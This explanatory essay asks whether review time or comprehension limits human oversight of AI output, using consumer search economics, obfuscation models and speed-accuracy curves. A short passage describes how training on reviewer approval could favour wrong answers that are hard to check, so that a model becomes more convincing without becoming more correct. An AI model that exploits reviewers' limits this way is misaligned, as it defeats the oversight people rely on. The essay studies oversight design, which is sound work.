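# What limits human oversight of AI: the time spent reviewing or the cost of understanding

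## The two costs of checking an AI system's work

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. Much of this is review, in which someone reads an output and decides whether to accept it. Suppose a language model has written a nine-page argument that a new dosing schedule for a blood thinner is safe for patients with weak kidneys. A hospital administrator with no training in pharmacology has ten minutes to approve or reject it. On page six, the argument relies on a figure for how fast the body clears the drug. That figure comes from a trial in people with healthy kidneys, so the conclusion fails.

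The administrator could miss this in several ways. The ten minutes may run out on page four. The administrator may reach page six without knowing that the kidneys clear this drug, so nothing about the trial looks odd. Or the figure may look a little odd, but the administrator signs anyway because checking the citation would take some effort. More time would help with the unread pages, but it would probably do little for someone who cannot tell why the choice of trial matters. A hospital that wants better reviews needs to know which failure it has before it spends anything.

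Economists and marketing researchers made a similar distinction decades ago when studying how consumers search for products. They separated the external cost of a search, which is money and time, from its internal cost, which is the mental effort of sorting and combining information. The distinction also applies, though imperfectly, to people who check AI output.

### Why people review AI output

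A reviewer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Papers on the subject also use the terms overseer, judge, evaluator and rater. During training, reviewers score or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scored well. A reviewer's mistake during training affects other answers too, because the model learns from it. After training, a reviewer may be the last person to see an output before it affects anyone.

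The AI output under review now includes much of the code used to build the next generation of models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). If a flaw in this code passes into a trained model, it may go undetected, and fixing it is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model.

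Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. In their view, people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something needs doing and have the power to do it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify well how much overseers must understand. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, warns that mandated oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

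Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check on their own. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a reviewer. Experimenters often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using such a protocol in production.

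In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem of overseeing AI as making effective use of limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The older definition concerns a shortage of human attention, and the newer one a shortage of human ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both, stating that supervision is hard to scale when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

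### Where the division comes from

The economics of search starts with *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961), which analyzes how long a buyer should keep canvassing sellers who ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, for example, Chevrolet dealers in Chicago quoted from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical car. In Stigler's simplest example, half of all sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who approaches one seller expects to pay $2.50. Approaching two brings the expected lowest price down to $2.25, three to $2.125, and four to about $2.06, so each further enquiry saves half as much as the one before. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected lowest of *n* quotes is 1/(*n* + 1), and one more enquiry saves 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Stigler argued that returns diminish however prices are distributed. The buyer should stop when another enquiry would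 cost as much as it is expected to save.

The cost in this account is almost entirely external. Stigler took it as roughly proportional to the number of sellers a buyer approaches, "for the chief cost is time". In his model, buyers know and understand a price as soon as a seller quotes it.

In *Needle in the Cyberstack*, Chiang, Dholakia and Westin (2004) distinguish between the external and internal costs of a consumer's search. External costs are the resources the consumer puts into the search, such as the price of acquiring information and the opportunity cost of the time. They depend on circumstances outside the consumer's control, so the consumer can only choose whether to incur them. Internal costs, which they call cognitive, are the effort of directing the search, sorting the information that comes in and integrating it with what the consumer already knows. These depend on the consumer's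 ability, which depends on intelligence, prior knowledge, education and training.

Chiang and colleagues adopt the claim from earlier psychological work that a search needs both ability and motivation, and that lacking either inhibits it. *A Proposed Model of External Consumer Information Search* (Schmidt and Spreng, 1996) likewise combines the two with the perceived costs and benefits of searching. For reviewers, ability corresponds to capacity, meaning whether they can follow the material, and motivation corresponds to willingness, meaning whether they choose to make the effort. Both belong to the internal side, and they are easy to confuse from outside because an unchecked citation looks the same whether the reviewer could not read it or did not bother.

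### What the consumer studies found

The early web tested whether external cost alone explains how much people search. Visiting another shop now took only a click, so by Stigler's reasoning people should have searched much more, but they mostly did not. Chiang and colleagues cite one study in which the average number of online stores shoppers visited ranged from 1.1 for books to 1.8 for travel, and another of 18,113 search engine users, 76% of whom never went past their first query. They argue that searching still took as much mental work as before. In their own experiments, which used a custom-built browser, people who knew more about the product category perceived a lower cognitive cost, and this affected how much they searched. Some results fit this explanation less well, since neither interruptions nor the amount of information displayed had a significant main effect. They also offer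 a simpler explanation, that people may shop online to save effort and so not want to spend the savings on more searching. Low search counts alone cannot rule out this unwillingness.

*Diagnosing the search cost effect* (Smith, Venkatraman and Dholakia, 1999) reports the experiment that bears most directly on review design, because it examined the two costs together. People searched for product information on a computer. The experimenters used the wait before information appeared as the external cost, and prior knowledge of the product category as a stand-in for the internal one. Knowledge led to more search only when waits were short. Knowledgeable consumers then turned to more complex and mentally demanding sources. People with little knowledge searched in largely the same way whatever the wait.

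So easier access helped the people who could already use what they found. If the pattern carries over, giving the hospital administrator an hour instead of ten minutes may change little, while giving a pharmacologist only ten minutes wastes most of what the pharmacologist knows. That is a large assumption, because the study measured how much people searched and by what means, not whether they chose well, and nobody in it had to decide whether a claim was true. *Search at different price levels* (Smith, 2000), a follow-up with telecommunications products, again found that both search cost and knowledge mattered, this time in how buyers' searches differed between premium-priced and cheaper products.

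Different kinds of knowledge also affect search differently. *Consumer Knowledge and External Pre-Purchase Information Search* (2014), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found that people tend to search for more information before buying when they know more or believe they know more, but less when they have direct experience with the product. Actual knowledge made more difference when the decision was complex, and believed knowledge when it was simple. Actual knowledge also led people to search more for credence products, whose quality buyers can hardly judge even after use, and relatively less for products they can judge by inspection.

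A model's argument in an unfamiliar field is much more like a credence product, whose quality is hard to judge even after use, than like a tin of paint. The finding on experience is more worrying for review. A reviewer who has approved two hundred sound outputs from the same model has plenty of direct experience with it, and may check the next one less carefully. This is a guess based on research on shoppers, since the meta-analysis did not study people reviewing AI outputs.

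### The same costs in a review

Applied to the dosing argument, the division looks like this:

| Cost | For a shopper | For the reviewer of the dosing argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External | Travelling to shops, waiting for pages to load | The ten minutes, the reviewer's wages, the fee for a journal article |
| Internal: capacity | Knowing what the technical specifications mean | Knowing how the body clears the drug, and noticing which patients the trial enrolled |
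| Internal: willingness | Bothering to read the terms of the warranty | Opening the cited trial instead of trusting the model's summary |

The capacity row includes both knowledge and cognitive load, which is how much material a person must hold and relate in mind at once to carry out a check. Each fact might be easy to understand alone, but to catch the mistake on page six, the administrator has to remember the patient group from page one and the drug's route out of the body from page three, and connect both to a detail of the trial. A text's legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check it, so the same nine pages may be legible to a pharmacologist but nearly illegible to the administrator. Legibility also matters for a model's reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text it writes on the way to its answer, which a reviewer may also be able to read.

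Gaube and colleagues reach nearly the same grouping without drawing on consumer research. They list knowledge, skills and motivation among the human factors that make oversight effective, and available time and resources among the organisational ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests one reason why even a capable reviewer might have little willingness to check a model's work. The reviewer may assume that the model must be very competent if someone is paying to have it evaluated, and then defer to it.

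One cost can sometimes be converted into the other. With a month instead of ten minutes, the administrator could learn some pharmacology. More practically, the hospital could pay a pharmacologist to do the review. That replaces an internal cost the administrator cannot meet with an external cost the hospital can. This works as long as the right expert exists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is about tasks beyond any single expert's ability, where it is impossible to hire one person who can follow the whole task.

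Because the two costs mix, asking which one is binding in a particular review is more useful than asking which is the limit in general. The binding cost is the one whose reduction would most improve the review, given the effort already put in. A review consists of separate checks, such as whether the trial's population matches the patients, and check reliability is the probability that a reviewer carries out a given check correctly. If that probability stays close to zero for the check that matters, however long the reviewer looks, Stigler's curve is flat from the start and extra time does not help, so understanding is the binding cost. Once a pharmacologist takes over the review, time may well become the binding cost instead.

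An organisation has to measure failures to see whether a change has improved anything. The most concerning failure is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The false positive rate measures this as the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approve, where "positive" means approval. In ordinary work nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so organisations can plant known errors in the material and measure how often reviewers catch them.

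### Where shopping and reviewing part ways

A reviewer judges whether something is true and can be confidently mistaken, whereas a shopper comparing options is the final authority on which one to prefer.

In Stigler's search model, another price quote never hurts a buyer, apart from the trouble of getting it, because the lowest price found so far can only stay the same or fall. But another page of a fluent, mistaken argument can leave a reviewer more convinced of the wrong conclusion. Extra reading can therefore do harm, which Stigler's stopping rule doesn't account for. The standard for success also differs, because a buyer needs only one good offer, while a reviewer who verifies eight of nine pages has still approved a dangerous dosing schedule if the error is on the ninth.

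Shoppers also bear their own losses and usually discover them. Here the administrator's patients bear the loss, and if a few of them bleed, it may take a long time for anyone to trace the bleeding to page six. Both facts weaken a reviewer's incentive to try, so the consumer literature probably understates how much willingness matters in reviewing. The division between the two costs still applies, and the waiting-time experiment still suggests that reducing one cost may do nothing for people held back by the other.

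### When the other side gains from a costly check

In markets, sellers can often raise these costs on purpose, a practice economists call obfuscation. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studies retailers on Pricewatch, a price-comparison site for computer parts. In the site's early days, it was not uncommon for a retailer to list a memory module at $1 and reveal a $40 shipping fee at checkout. After Pricewatch required retailers to offer ground shipping for no more than $11, some left the shipping column blank, and one announced that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Demand for the cheapest modules was so sensitive to price that a simple rule would predict margins of 3% to 6%, yet the retailer whose records the paper uses earned about 12%. Shoppers' confusion explains only part of that gap. Some of it comes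 from selling upgrades to people attracted by the low price, which can raise profits even when shoppers infer every price correctly.

Sellers as a group benefit when searching is hard. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, explain why a single seller would make its own price harder to learn. In one of their models, each extra hour of shopping is more unpleasant than the last. Suppose the total unpleasantness of shopping for *t* hours is *t*², and learning a price takes at least an hour. A second visit then adds 2² − 1² = 3. If the first shop drags its visit out to two hours, the second visit adds 3² − 2² = 5, so the shopper is more likely to buy at the first shop. That shop can then raise its price a little without losing customers. When outside improvements make searching easier, sellers in this model add obfuscation until they have offset the gain.

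Approval rewards a model in training much as a sale rewards a seller. If reviewers approve wrong answers more often when the answers are hard to check, training on their approval will favour wrong answers that are hard to check. A model can then become more convincing without becoming more correct, even without any intention to deceive. This also suggests, though only by analogy, that further training against the same reviewers could cancel some of the benefit of giving them better tools.

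The parallel is imperfect, however. In Ellison and Wolitzky's models, a monopolist has no reason to obfuscate, because the purpose of wasting shoppers' time is to keep them away from rivals. A reviewer who can only accept or reject one AI model's answer is like a monopolist's customer, with no other answer to turn to. The closer match is a setting in which difficulty hides the quality of what is being judged.

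*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as up to 20 positive and negative integers that summed to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number and earned more for accuracy, while the sender earned more for high guesses. When the number was 1 or 2, over 72% of senders used 15 integers or more, and this increased their earnings. Receivers guessed 1.18 too high on average when the number was 1. In theory, long reports should disappear, because a sender with a 10 will show it plainly, receivers will then infer that anyone hiding has at most a 9, so a sender with a 9 will show it too, and so on down. Yet the pattern persisted over 30 rounds with feedback after each.

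Fewer than 4% of receivers hit the time limit, and the mistakes remained large without them, so time was not the main obstacle. Jin and colleagues trace the errors to receivers who did not realise that a long report was bad news (12.6% of subjects held such beliefs) and to receivers who overrated their own arithmetic (33.8%). This is obfuscation through internal cost, even though the task was only addition. The experiment does not cleanly separate people who could not add the numbers from people who did not make the effort.

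Treating anything hard to follow as a bad sign would have worked as a defence in that game, where all the complexity was unnecessary, but it can fail elsewhere. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who sets both the quality and the complexity of a product, and an agent who can only accept or reject it. This is about as close to AI review as this literature comes. In the model, low-quality products need not be complex, and when the interests of designer and agent move closer together, products become both more complex and better. A correct argument about drug clearance may also have to be difficult. If a hospital rejects everything its reviewers cannot follow, it will lose good answers to hard questions, though approving it all would reward obscurity.

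## How to tell which cost limits a review

Researchers disagree about what limits human oversight. Some measure oversight in hours, or in the number of questions a person has to answer. Others think the limit is comprehension, and that more hours help only a reviewer who can follow the material. An organisation that takes the first view will spend its budget on more reviewers or longer reviews, while one that takes the second will spend it on training reviewers, bringing in experts or rewriting what reviewers read.

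### Hours or comprehension

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat time as the main limit on oversight. They argue that as machine work becomes cheap, growth comes to depend on how much of it people can verify in their limited hours. In their model, capacity to verify is experience multiplied by hours, so an hour from an expert counts for several from a novice. They add that experience builds up only through past work, so nobody can expand this capacity quickly by adding hours, even though the formula alone would let a novice make up for inexperience by working longer.

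Theorists who study debate count human judgments instead of hours. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier proofs in which an algorithm can catch a false claim by asking a person only a few questions. Those proofs treat the person's answers as correct by definition, so they don't cover a reviewer who cannot follow the question. In the paper's own protocol, the person carries out the checks, and the guarantee depends on how often they get one wrong.

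Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat comprehension as the main limit on oversight. They define a "cognitive integrity threshold" as the least understanding a person needs to oversee an AI system in a given role. Someone above it can check more than whether an output looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to pass a case to somebody else. Strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. They argue that oversight collapses abruptly below the threshold, and the person keeps approving outputs they cannot judge. This is a position paper with no new data, so the abrupt collapse remains a hypothesis.

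Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that both time and understanding limit review. Verification debt is the checking left undone when people build on an AI contribution without examining it. It grows because AI produces material faster than experts can evaluate it, and because evaluation may demand more expertise and attention than anyone has available. In their example from mathematics, time ran short when OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts while mathematicians were still digesting its long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem from a month earlier. Review also takes understanding, because software can check a proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether the statement expresses the problem that mathematicians meant.

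Celik and Al-Hashimi also remark that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, or be beyond a researcher from another field. The difference matters when designing a review, because more time will eventually let the novice assess the claim but may never be enough for the researcher from another field.

### A curve with a pace and a ceiling

Psychologists have a standard way to separate slow people from people who cannot do a task. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews a long line of research on how decisions become more accurate as people take longer over them. Experimenters can make people answer at different moments and plot accuracy against time. The curve typically rises quickly and then flattens. Applied to a review, a simple version is

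c(t) = L(1 − exp(−t/T)),

where c is the chance that a reviewer has caught a particular error after *t* minutes. L is the ceiling, the chance of catching it however long the review lasts, and it depends on what the reviewer understands. T is the pace, the number of minutes the reviewer needs to get about 63% of the way to the ceiling. The usual formula, as in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, also includes a delay before accuracy starts to rise. In the dosing review that delay is real, since the administrator learns nothing about page six before reaching it, but the arithmetic is easier without it.

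Suppose one reviewer is an administrator who reads quickly but understands little pharmacology, and another is a pharmacologist who understands nearly everything but traces each citation slowly.

| Invented reviewer | Ceiling L | Pace T | Caught in 10 minutes | Caught in 20 minutes | Caught in 10 minutes with a higher ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator | 0.5 | 5 minutes | 43% | 49% | 69% (L = 0.8) |
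| Pharmacologist | 0.9 | 20 minutes | 35% | 57% | 39% (L = 1) |

Doubling the administrator's time adds only six percentage points, and no amount of extra time could add more than seven, whereas better understanding adds 26. For the pharmacologist, extra time adds 22 points and perfect understanding adds only four. The administrator does better at ten minutes, but the pharmacologist does better after about fifteen. A hospital that compared them in ten-minute trials would therefore choose the wrong person for reviews longer than about fifteen minutes.

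To find which cost limits the review, the hospital has to compare how much detection would improve if it spent a little more on review time or on understanding. It can do this by measuring a higher ceiling in minutes of review. When the administrator has already spent ten minutes, raising the ceiling by one percentage point improves detection as much as about 38 more seconds of review. After twenty minutes, it is worth more than five more minutes. The hospital can then compare the cost of raising the ceiling, for instance by having someone rewrite the argument, with the wages for that extra time. Comparing equal percentage increases would always favor understanding, because in this formula a 10% rise in the ceiling always raises detection by 10%, while 10% more time always raises it by less.

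### Does the ceiling exist?

Two recent models of people checking AI work use this curve with the ceiling fixed at 1. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives one form of the chance of detecting an error as 1 − exp(−α*s*), where *s* is effort and α is the worker's skill. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses 1 − exp(−V/κ), where V is the minutes spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Skill in these formulas affects only how fast people find errors, so anyone with unlimited effort would find them all.

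Lijo shows that a worker who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time will miss errors in the same percentage of outputs however often the AI is wrong, as long as checking is worthwhile at all. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. The worker then misses errors in about 0.85% of outputs. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, reaching that rate means checking for about twelve minutes.

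If the ceiling drops to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, half the errors, or 5% of outputs, get through whatever the worker does. Another 0.85% get through as before, so the total is nearly seven times as high, and it now rises with the AI's error rate. Each minute of checking also finds only half as much, so a reviewer who understands less should stop sooner, in this case after about nine minutes.

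There is little good evidence on whether real ceilings fall below 1 for long documents. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, 28 people searched images for a target, and an exponential curve fitted their search times closely, which supports the general shape. But the fitted equation rises to 100% by construction, so it can't be used to tell whether the real ceiling is lower.

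Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, separately estimated how accurate people eventually became (the ceiling) and how fast they got there (the pace). Twenty-two young people listened to sentences such as "The book that the editor admired ripped" and judged whether they were acceptable. They answered repeatedly as each sentence ended, prompted by 15 tones 350 milliseconds apart, so the experimenters could track each listener's accuracy over time. People with larger vocabularies, the study's measure of reading ability, reached a higher ceiling, but the study found no effect of ability on pace. Putting eight words between the noun and its verb lowered the ceiling from 2.41 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is guessing. These judgments took seconds, and 22 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in pace. Still, the experiment shows that ability can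 change the ceiling without visibly changing the pace.

In code review, expertise seems to affect both the time spent reviewing and the difficulty of understanding the code. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites research in which reviewers whose expertise did not match the code were slower and less effective. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an earlier experiment in which working memory correlated with finding defects spread across several places in the code. To find the error in the dosing argument, the administrator likewise has to connect page six with pages one and three.

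### An experiment that would decide it

An experimenter could give reviewers AI-written arguments, half of them sound and half with one planted error, and vary the review time, the clarity of the argument, and the reviewer's expertise and pay. Four review times, say 5, 10, 20 and 60 minutes, and two levels of each other factor make 32 combinations. The clear and unclear versions of an argument must make the same claims and contain the same error. Reviewers should have to say where the error is. The sound arguments are included because someone who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

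An experimenter can't assign expertise at random, so pharmacologists may differ from administrators in care or interest as well as knowledge. Teaching a random half of the administrators the few facts that the check requires would partly solve this. Review time needs a minimum as well as a maximum, because reviewers who see nothing wrong will leave early if they can. The experimenter could also collect repeated answers, as Johns and colleagues did, by asking reviewers for their current verdict at each time point, though people may be reluctant to change a verdict they have already given.

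The sixty-minute condition is essential because reviewers with very different ceilings can perform almost identically in a short review. Suppose one reviewer has a ceiling of 0.9 and a pace of 20 minutes, and another has a ceiling of 0.45 and a pace of 10. After two minutes they catch 9% and 8% of errors, a difference too small for any experiment of practical size to detect. After an hour they catch 86% and 45%. A deadline can also produce what looks like a ceiling. Huang and colleagues cap effort at 1, so a worker with a skill of 0.5 never detects more than 39% of errors in the exponential version of their model, even though no error in the model is beyond anyone's understanding.

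| Result | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Detection keeps climbing, and everyone ends near the same high level | Time is the limit; knowledge and clear writing only make people faster |
| Curves flatten at different heights for experts and novices, or for clear and unclear text | Comprehension is the limit |
| Extra time helps experts and does little for novices | Time limits the experts and comprehension limits the novices |
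| A bonus raises detection although the minutes stay the same | Willingness is the limit |

The experiment on shoppers who waited for product information suggests that extra time would mainly help experts. If reviewers do no better with more time, that result can be misleading, because they may have given up after ten minutes and sat out the rest. If a bonus improves their performance in these longer reviews, they had not been trying.

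Detecting a small effect takes a large study. An experimenter needs roughly 1,100 planted errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the administrator's rise from 43% to 49% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise from 43% to 69% takes about 55 in each condition. An ordinary hospital trial could easily miss a small effect of extra time and report that it made no difference.

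A brief search found no study that tests these four factors in combination with human reviewers of AI output. The closest is *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), in which 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. Each worker did the task under three conditions: a 50-cent bonus for every correct answer, the same bonus with an 80-cent loss for every wrong answer, and a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Separate groups saw the advice with no explanation, with highlighted words, or with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

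The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first decision, but accuracy barely moved. This would be expected if people could do little better than guess, and people working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, compared with 50% by guessing. The time limit lowered accuracy slightly, but people used only 20 of their 30 seconds on average, so Haduong and Smith blame rushing rather than a lack of time. The study doesn't settle whether time or understanding limits review, because it never combined the time limit with the threatened loss, it didn't compare experts with novices, and the task was so hard that little could have improved accuracy.

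In a pathology task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that time pressure raised people's reliance on AI advice from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their confidence hardly changed. The experimenters did not vary how hard the material was to understand, so the result cannot show whether time or difficulty of understanding limits a review more.

A hospital will not run 32 conditions, but a simpler test can give it part of the answer. When a reviewer approves an argument with a planted error, someone can point to the faulty paragraph and ask whether anything in it is wrong. If the reviewer now sees the problem, more time or care would probably have been enough to catch it. If not, the reviewer needs more knowledge or a clearer text. Because pointing to a paragraph suggests that it contains an error, the test should also include some sound paragraphs.

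### Measuring the mental work

Most organisations can log how long each review takes, but review time is a poor measure of effort. It depends partly on how cautious reviewers choose to be, and a long review may come from a careful expert or a confused novice. Because caution affects how long people take, *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns against using either speed or accuracy alone to measure ability.

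Short reviews are just as ambiguous. In *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of aircraft engine blades, inspectors spent longer on blades with nicks and tears than on blades with dents, although nicks and tears are easier to see. They often missed the dents and spent about as long on dented blades as on sound ones. A log of review times would look the same whether a blade had no defect or had one the inspector missed.

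Review time can also stay the same while judgments change. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared three formats of explanation. Participants agreed with the AI 89%, 77% or 67% of the time depending on the format, but their completion times did not differ significantly. When review time does fall, the reason may be misplaced trust. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the system drafting some financial briefs made errors at a tenth of its true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. A manager reading the log would have mistaken this for an improvement. People may not change their checking as much as this AI reviewer did.

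Comprehension questions come closest to measuring a reviewer's capacity. The hospital might ask reviewers why it matters which patients a trial enrolled. Lin and colleagues recommend testing people without AI assistance, since a good answer given with the model's summary on screen may only show that the person can read the summary. The questions should come after the verdict, because they can reveal the error. Even then, a reviewer who answers correctly may have known the fact but failed to think of it during the review.

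NASA-TLX, a widely used workload questionnaire, asks people to rate a task on six scales. One scale concerns mental demand and another how hurried or rushed the pace was, as worded in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026). A total score therefore combines mental demand and time pressure, which a review designer wants to separate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of people judging AI answers, left out the scales for time pressure and physical demand. That gives a cleaner measure of mental work but makes it impossible to compare it with time pressure. Reporting each scale separately seems better. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), the average workload people predicted for doing tasks with AI matched the average they later reported, but three of the individual scales differed.

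Some researchers measure load without asking people to rate it. One method is to add a second task, such as pressing a key at every tone, and treat slower responses as a sign that the main task is using up attention. The second task also uses attention, so it can make people miss errors they would otherwise catch. Another method is to record pupils, which widen with mental effort. This does not interrupt the reader, but pupils also respond to light. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) recorded pupils and NASA-TLX workload ratings while people read news articles. The ratings differed between political and lifestyle articles, but the pupil measurements were nearly identical, at 2.465 and 2.473 in one condition. The pupil measure may have missed a real difference, or political articles may only have felt harder.

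A more basic limitation of ratings, second tasks and pupil dilation is that they measure the mental work a reviewer did, and a reviewer who misses a problem may have done very little. An administrator who has never heard that the kidneys clear this drug will read page six easily and rate its mental demand as low. Low mental load is a good sign only if reviewers also catch most of the errors, so these measures should be combined with planted errors.

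### Is mental effort only time under another name?

One objection is that the internal cost is not separate from the cost of time. Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed that the feeling of effort tracks an opportunity cost. People can use faculties such as working memory for only a few things at once, so checking a citation keeps them from using those faculties for something more rewarding, and they experience that loss as effort. On this view, tedious checks and long checks are both costly because they keep the reviewer from doing something else.

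This is a reasonable account of willingness, but the cost it describes comes from using certain mental faculties, not from the minutes spent. A reviewer can think about something else while waiting ten minutes for a file, but not while tracing clearance rates for ten minutes. The account also explains why people discount rewards that take effort, which matters for reviewers who choose not to check. It does not address whether a reviewer who made every effort would succeed.

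A harder objection is that reviewers can often gain expertise if they have enough time. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 200 hours of study would raise the administrator's ceiling from 0.5 to 0.8. That is twenty hours per review if there are only ten reviews, and the hospital should hire a pharmacologist instead, but over 2,000 reviews it is six minutes each, which may be worthwhile even after allowing for skills that fade. Over months, time can make up for a lack of understanding if the work repeats and somebody already knows what to teach. The ceiling is more or less fixed during a single review, so any claim about whether time or understanding limits oversight should state the time horizon.

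Huang and colleagues combine time and attention into a single budget in one extension of their model. When the budget is small, some workers who would otherwise do a task by hand lack the time and attention to do so, and those who are poor at verifying give it to the AI without checking the result. A single budget is enough to predict that behaviour, but a manager can't use it to decide whether to add hours or make the work easier to follow.

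Rational inattention, an economic theory that goes back to work by Christopher Sims in 2003, treats people as choosing how much information to take in when attention is costly. They may therefore sensibly decide on incomplete information. In a common version, the cost is proportional to the amount of uncertainty a person removes. Suppose an output is equally likely to be right or wrong, a correct verdict is worth S to the reviewer, and each unit of information costs *k* in attention. A reviewer who chooses optimally will then be right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−S/*k*)). That is 73% when S equals *k*, 88% when S is twice *k* and 98% when S is four times *k*.

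Accuracy depends only on the ratio of S to *k*, so doubling the reviewer's stake has the same effect as making the information half as hard to absorb. A hospital therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether its reviewers find the material hard or have too little reason to care. To find out, it has to change the pay and the text separately. The formula also implies that a large enough bonus will always make the reviewer almost certain to be right, which is hard to believe of an administrator who lacks the relevant fact and cannot look it up. If raising the bonus stops improving detection while reviewers still have plenty of time, capacity is the more likely limit. Haduong and Smith's workers showed roughly that pattern when they stood to lose money, but people barely beat guessing on that task, so the workers had little understanding to apply, whatever the stakes.

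## Find out whether reviewers choose not to check

A pharmacologist might approve the model's dosing argument without opening the trial on page six, even though they would easily see that the trial enrolled the wrong patients if they looked. The model is usually right, the check takes fifteen minutes, and probably nobody will notice if they skip it. A bonus or a direct link to the table of patients might get the pharmacologist to check, but more training in pharmacology would not help.

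Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a short formula. They assume that a reviewer can either accept the AI's answer or work one out independently. A right answer earns the reviewer γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. A rational reviewer then accepts the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β),

where P_AI is the chance that the AI is right and P_H is the chance that the reviewer would be right alone. Say the pharmacologist would be right 90% of the time and the model 80%, the effort is worth $10, and the gap between a right and a wrong verdict is worth $50. The bar for accepting is then 0.9 − 10/50 = 0.7, so the pharmacologist accepts the answer of a worse judge. With $200 at stake the bar rises to 0.85, and the pharmacologist does the work. Nothing in the formula requires misplaced trust, because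 this reviewer knows exactly how reliable the model is.

By contrast, an administrator who would be right only 60% of the time always does better to accept the model's answer, however much money is at stake, because the threshold for accepting it never rises above 0.6. Higher stakes can make checking worth the effort but can't make up for a lack of ability, so changing the stakes can help to tell the two problems apart.

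### Mazes that anyone could check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 online workers that tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answers. Earlier studies had mostly found that explaining an AI's answers does not stop people from accepting the wrong ones. Some researchers blamed biases in human thinking, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the task.

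Participants had to find the true exit from a maze with one starting point and four possible exits. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the main task. Some also saw the AI's path through the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake.

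The first experiment (340 people) compared the AI's answer alone with the answer plus a highlighted path. The second replaced the highlighting with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which contain the same information but are harder to use. The fourth (114 people) used only hard mazes and paid each person one cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other.

| Overreliance was lower with | Than with | Difference | 95% credible interval |
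| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy mazes, answer only | Medium mazes, answer only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted path, easy mazes | Answer only | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path, medium mazes | Answer only | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path, hard mazes | Answer only | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path, medium mazes | Written directions | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path, hard mazes | Written directions | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
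| 50 cents per correct maze | 1 cent per correct maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

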